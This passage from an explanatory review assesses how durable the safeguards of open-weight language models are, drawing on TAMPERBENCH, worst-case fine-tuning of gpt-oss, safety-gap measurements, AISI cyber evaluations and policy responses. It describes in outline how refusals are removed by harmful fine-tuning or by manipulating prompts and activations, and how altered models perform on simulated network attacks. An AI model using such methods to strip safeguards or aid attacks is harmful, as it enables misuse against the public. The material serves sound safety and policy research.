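In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined TAR and RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal representation of harmful material towards random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that it still refused over 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but their procedure had no randomness, so every run gave the same result. When Qi, Wei and colleagues allowed ordinary random variation, both defences could fail. Small differences in the software, the training set-up or the format of the test questions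 could also change the result drastically.

This is damaging because Qi and colleagues mostly used the kinds of attack that the developers had said their safeguards could withstand. They also found that methods meant to erase knowledge often left it easy to recover. TAR's developers at first claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 training steps, but in the revised version of their paper they claim resistance to hundreds.

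### Models that spoil when retrained for harm

Yang's third suggestion, the "self-destructing" model, takes its name from Peter Henderson and co-authors, who proposed the idea in *Self-Destructing Models* (2022). They trained a model so that adapting it to one harmful task would take more data, computing power and skill, while its intended use stayed intact. The method does not destroy the model, and they presented it as a supplement to licences and access controls. They showed that it could work on a BERT-type model, an older, smaller kind used mainly to analyse text. A chatbot can do harm in thousands of ways, so making one task harder provides far less protection than Yang's team had in mind.

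TAR adopted part of this approach, including the simulated attacks. A 2025 method called Self-Degraded Defense (SDD) is closer to the name, since it is meant to make a model lose its general ability when someone fine-tunes it maliciously. This is attractive in theory because the attacker gets a model that complies with harmful requests but is no longer useful. But SDD takes effect only if the attacker retrains the model, so it would not stop attacks that leave the weights unchanged. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper whose test models include a self-destructive one, argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, because they can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with fewer resources.

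### What a common test found

Until recently, each group tested its own defence with its own attacks and measures, so nobody could say which defence worked best. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering, including harmful and harmless fine-tuning. For nearly every pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 variants and kept the most harmful result.

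They improved on Yang's violation rate in two ways. Their harmfulness score, from 0 to 1, reflects whether the model answered and how specific and convincing the answer was. They also counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a test of general ability. This rule should have favoured SDD, because an attack that ruined the model would not have counted.

Every one of the 21 models had a worst result above 0.74. The set included five versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with published defences, of which CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, and TAR were the only two to show any improvement:

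| Version of Llama 3 8B Instruct | General ability before attack | Worst harmfulness after attack |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | about 0.45 | 0.88 |
| CRL | about 0.45 | 0.87 |
| TAR | about 0.18 | about 0.76 |

TAR held up best, by 0.12, but removed more than half of the model's general ability. Few people would choose that model, and a developer who published it would probably lose users to an undefended rival. CRL preserved general ability but gave almost no protection against malicious training. It helped somewhat against accidents, lowering average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26.

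Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. SDD, CRL and two others left the average score within 0.04 of the score with no defence on both of the safety-trained or instruction-following models for which they report this comparison. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model but did not lower it on the other two. The remaining two defences wrecked the Llama models' general ability without making them safe.

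The results were better against a much weaker attack, which was short and used mostly harmless examples. After some tuning, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of a Llama model only from 0.56 to 0.41. Such protection could be useful to a company that fine-tunes a model in good faith on data it hasn't checked properly, but it would not stop a determined attacker.

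Hossain and colleagues also tested larger models than Yang's team had the resources to test. In a smaller trial, harmful fine-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 0.93, both higher than their 8-billion-parameter relatives, so size alone gave no protection. They did not test pretraining data filtering, so their conclusion applies only to defences that developers add to a finished model.

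Other evidence from 2026 supports this. Casper and colleagues observe that developers often report resistance to training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the best defences last only several hundred steps when outsiders test them. They think methods applied after the main training run may be fundamentally limited. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), from May, reaches the conclusion stated in its title. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), also from May, sorts fifteen defences into types and tests six, recording harmfulness and ability as training continues. These repeated measurements are more informative than a single score because a defence can seem effective at the point where its developers stopped training, then fail soon afterwards.

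### The test a defence would have to pass

No defence can be unbreakable, and Yang's position doesn't require one to be. In their paper on durability, Qi and colleagues point to the ratings that testers give to safes. A TL-15 safe has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so a buyer knows what the rating means, even though it doesn't cover an hour-long attack or the use of explosives.

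A comparable rating for an open-weight model would have to come from testers who did not build the defence but know how it works. They would have to choose their own attacks, including some that need no training and some that supply information the model lacks, and report the worst result, not the average. The defended model would also have to remain good enough for people to want it. The tests would not need to cover attackers with very large budgets because, as Tamirisa and colleagues point out, someone able to spend a large part of the cost of the main training run could train a model without safeguards in the first place.

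Several hundred steps is far below that limit. Casper and colleagues estimate that even attacks of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A count of steps is also a poor measure because it leaves out the skill and data an attacker needs, and the skill is getting easier to come by. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that once an attacker has a model that can do the engineering, tamper resistance largely comes down to raising the cost of an attack. Developers can't replace weights they have already published when attacks improve, so a rating for those weights would need a wide margin from the start.

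No defence tested so far has passed such a test. Pretraining data filtering comes closest, for knowledge of biology, but the figure of 10,000 steps comes from its own developers. Two of them, O'Brien and Casper, also led the survey that found such figures shrink when outsiders run the tests. Filtering also has to happen before or during the main training run, so it could support Yang's position only for models that nobody has trained yet.

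## How much harm the removal of safeguards adds

No defence tested so far reliably survives retraining, so a developer who publishes weights has to assume that somebody will remove the refusals. The harm then depends on what the altered model can help people do. Yang's near-total violation rates don't measure this, because they also count answers that are wrong or that anyone could find with a web search.

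### Six steps for judging a risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the harm they add beyond what closed models and older technology already make possible. They set out six steps for doing this, based on how computer security specialists analyse threats. The table illustrates the steps with a model that will write scam emails once someone has removed its refusals. This example is not one of their findings.

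| Step | What an analyst has to establish | Illustration: scam emails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | A small criminal group imitates a bank |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this harm happens without open models | Criminals already write such emails themselves or with other tools |
| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Email filters, banks' fraud checks and criminal law |
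| 4. Marginal risk | Evidence that open models add harm despite those defences | More people lose money because the emails are more convincing or more numerous |
| 5. Ease of defence | How far defenders could adapt | Filter makers use the same models to improve their filters |
| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions the answer depends on | Filters improve as fast as the emails do |

The fourth step matters most. Kapoor and colleagues point out that existing filters can catch a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it, so a model could write excellent scams and add little harm. But it could also make personal, well-written scams cheap enough to send to everyone. Researchers might be able to distinguish these cases by counting victims, but not by counting how often the model refuses.

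Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. They added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong. On biological weapons, they cited two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information they would need. They also noted that finding information may not be the hardest part of such an attack.

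The framework does not always support openness. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models had made such images much easier to produce without special skills, some of the models ran on a phone, and there were already victims. In judging the risk from software flaws, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly favour attackers. Those assumptions date from February 2024 and now need checking.

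Several of the 25 authors worked for companies with an interest in open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. They nevertheless acknowledged that the framework cannot weigh a model's benefits against its risks or cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### The American decision to monitor

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, to study open weights. In July 2024, the agency recommended that the government watch for risks but not restrict the models then available (NTIA, 2024). It accepted that people can remove safeguards by fine-tuning, as Yang had found, and then distribute the altered model freely, which limits what safeguards can achieve.

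NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater with open weights than with comparable closed models. It had to exceed the risk from search engines, other technology and smaller AI models, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters. It also had to come from future releases and go beyond the risk from models already in circulation.

Applied strictly, these conditions would exclude everything Yang's team demonstrated, because anyone could already download all eight models and five of them had only 7 billion parameters. Excluding them makes sense when a government is deciding whether to restrict weights, since a new rule cannot recall existing copies. It makes less sense as a way to measure danger, because a model that is already available can still be harmful. NTIA partly anticipated this objection and said that the existence of unsafe systems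 did not make it wise to publish another.

NTIA mostly concluded that the size of particular threats was unknown. In its *Public Safety* chapter, it calls the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear and suggests that, in the near term, open weights might help attackers most with phishing and similar deception. It states that no model at the time, open or closed, offered more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than information on the internet.

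Evidence about released models is a weak guide to stronger future ones. NTIA conceded that existing research offered "relatively little support" for judging future releases, and that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might emerge only after a model was out. Under its plan, the government would collect evidence, set thresholds for concern and restrict access if a later evaluation justified it. Because nobody can recall published weights, that evaluation could come too late for the most effective remedy, withholding them. Monitoring was a reasonable answer for the models of 2024, but for much stronger models it is safe only if they are also tested before release.

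### OpenAI's test of its own model

OpenAI ran such a test before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, cite "Shadow Alignment" among the evidence that outsiders can remove an open model's safeguards. They therefore thought it a mistake to judge a release only by how often the original model refuses. They acted as a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build such a model from scratch.

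OpenAI researchers produced a version of the larger gpt-oss model that refused almost nothing and kept its general ability. They then trained it to do as well as possible in biology and hacking, and compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3. The company had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could, for instance, give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the two scored about the same, and the altered model scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1. But on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss. In cybersecurity, the altered model scored below o3 on every test. No model completed the simulated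 attacks on computer networks without hints, and the extra training hardly helped, because most failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly or stopping too soon.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability but would not substantially advance what was possible, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. Their comparison with other models has biases in both directions. They did not give the rival open models the same harmful training as gpt-oss, which exaggerates gpt-oss's lead. But in biology they also compared it with a non-refusing version of o3 that the public could not use. That version represented the most an attacker might get out of o3 by evading its safeguards. If real attackers would get less, gpt-oss adds more than the comparison suggests. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although it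 did consult outside groups.

The reference point for marginal risk also moved quickly. In July 2025, a year after NTIA's report, OpenAI began treating another closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. An equally capable open model would have raised very different concerns, even if its marginal risk over ChatGPT Agent were zero.

Wallace and colleagues saw a related problem with relying on marginal risk alone. Suppose each new open model scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous biology. Every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet after ten releases the best open model would score thirty points higher. Wallace and colleagues argued that developers should also consider absolute risk, because small increases could add up to a dangerous level even if no single release stood out.

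### How the danger changes with size

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured what happens to models of different sizes when they lose their safeguards. They combined a model's willingness to answer with an estimate of what it knows:

effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

The compliance rate is the share of dangerous questions that the model answers. Accuracy is measured on harmless multiple-choice questions about related knowledge, because a direct test would need dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing those would itself be a risk. The safety gap is the increase in the model's effective dangerous capability when the safeguards are removed.

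The main results concern biology and five Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The original models usually complied with fewer than 5 per cent of the dangerous requests, but complied with up to 95 per cent once their safeguards were removed. In one version of the test, the researchers needed only 51 harmful examples to remove the safeguards. Removing them barely changed accuracy, which rose with model size from about 55 per cent to about 85 per cent. At 95 per cent compliance, effective dangerous capability would therefore be about 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest, although the two would have looked equally dangerous by Yang's violation rate.

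Nearly all the original models scored below 0.05, whatever their size. A developer who tested only these models, with their safeguards in place, would see a low and steady risk while the knowledge the models refused to share kept growing.

The formula probably makes small models look more dangerous than they are. A model that knew nothing but answered everything would score about 0.25, because guessing gets a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right. O'Brien and colleagues, who tested data filtering, reached 46 per cent on the biology questions just by choosing the longest answer, so the smallest Llama's 55 per cent is not impressive. Danger may therefore rise more steeply with model size than the scores do. Dombrowski and colleagues add that the formula may overstate the danger of any model that answers dangerous questions less well than harmless ones on the same subject.

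They also found that fine-tuning typically lowered the rated quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though by less in larger models. Yang's team had not found this drop, and multiple-choice tests had not detected it. A second technique for removing refusals left quality almost unchanged, so an attacker can avoid the loss.

The safety gap compares a model without safeguards to its protected version, so it measures how much of the model's safety depended on refusals. It leaves out the other half of Kapoor's comparison, which is with other sources of information. A model with a very large gap might still give a criminal no information they couldn't get from a textbook or a closed model.

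### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK's AI Security Institute has made part of that missing comparison for cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), it estimates that the best open models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. AISI also tested the models on simulated networks. The main one requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on it as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025. Refusals hardly interfered with testing the open models.

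Price matters as well as skill. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but someone attacking many poorly defended targets might prefer seventy attempts with it to one with Opus.

AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would have better tools. The gap measures that advantage in months, and it has been shrinking.

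This trend is a poor basis for forecasting, because the models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the best American models. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 also never gained full control when tested on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

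Kimi K3 still completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, so attacking it was easier than breaking into a well-run company would be. But the existence of better closed models does not make this ability less useful to an attacker.

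AISI nevertheless credits open weights with benefits. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues also consider open-weight models especially valuable to people with few resources, but warn that the models' safeguards are easier to remove and that people can use the models without being monitored.

### Where governments stand

The United States has left open models out of pre-release testing, which would matter most for them. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 calling for a framework to test advanced models before release. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the voluntary framework covers only closed models and states that nothing in it restricts open ones after release. In August, officials told companies that they were considering extending it to open weights, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open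 Models* (2026). If removable safeguards were the main concern, open models would come first, because a company can still correct a closed model after release.

China can stop its companies from publishing weights but has not done so. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials did not regard the open release of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. In his July speech, President Xi encouraged openness but also demanded security and control, and Webster thinks that growing cyber ability could lead the government to favour control. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reported that in October the government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find software flaws. A general model that somebody can retrain for either purpose would be harder to classify.

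Moonshot acted without waiting for a rule. It said it had removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a marginal-risk standard. It permits the gradual increase that worried Wallace and colleagues, since an open model can improve a great deal without surpassing the best closed one.

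The European Union's AI Act partly exempts open models from its obligations, as Kapoor and colleagues noted soon after negotiators had agreed on it.

### Measurements that would settle more of the dispute

The most useful experiment would measure what people can achieve with an altered model, which none of these tests did. Before a release, testers could give beginners harmless tasks that need the same skills as a dangerous one. Some would use the open model with its refusals removed, some a closed model with its safeguards on, and others only a search engine and ordinary software. If all three groups did about equally well, Lambert's case for publishing would be strong, even if the safeguards could be removed in an afternoon. If the group with the altered model did much better, Lermen and his co-authors would have the evidence they lacked in 2023. Testers would also have to set a limit on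 absolute ability in advance, because otherwise each new model could pass merely by being similar to the previous one.

For cyberattacks, whether the lag between closed and open models is long enough depends on how quickly users install patches. Researchers could count how many of the serious flaws a new closed model finds are still unpatched when an open model can exploit them. A four-month lag would be ample if most users installed patches within two months, but far too short if half still had not done so after a year.

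Investigators could also record which models criminals use and whether anyone had altered them. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models to automate the search for software flaws. Records of misuse will always be incomplete, because developers can't see what people do with a model on their own computers. A low count of known cases would therefore be weaker evidence for open release than a trial in which the altered model failed to help.
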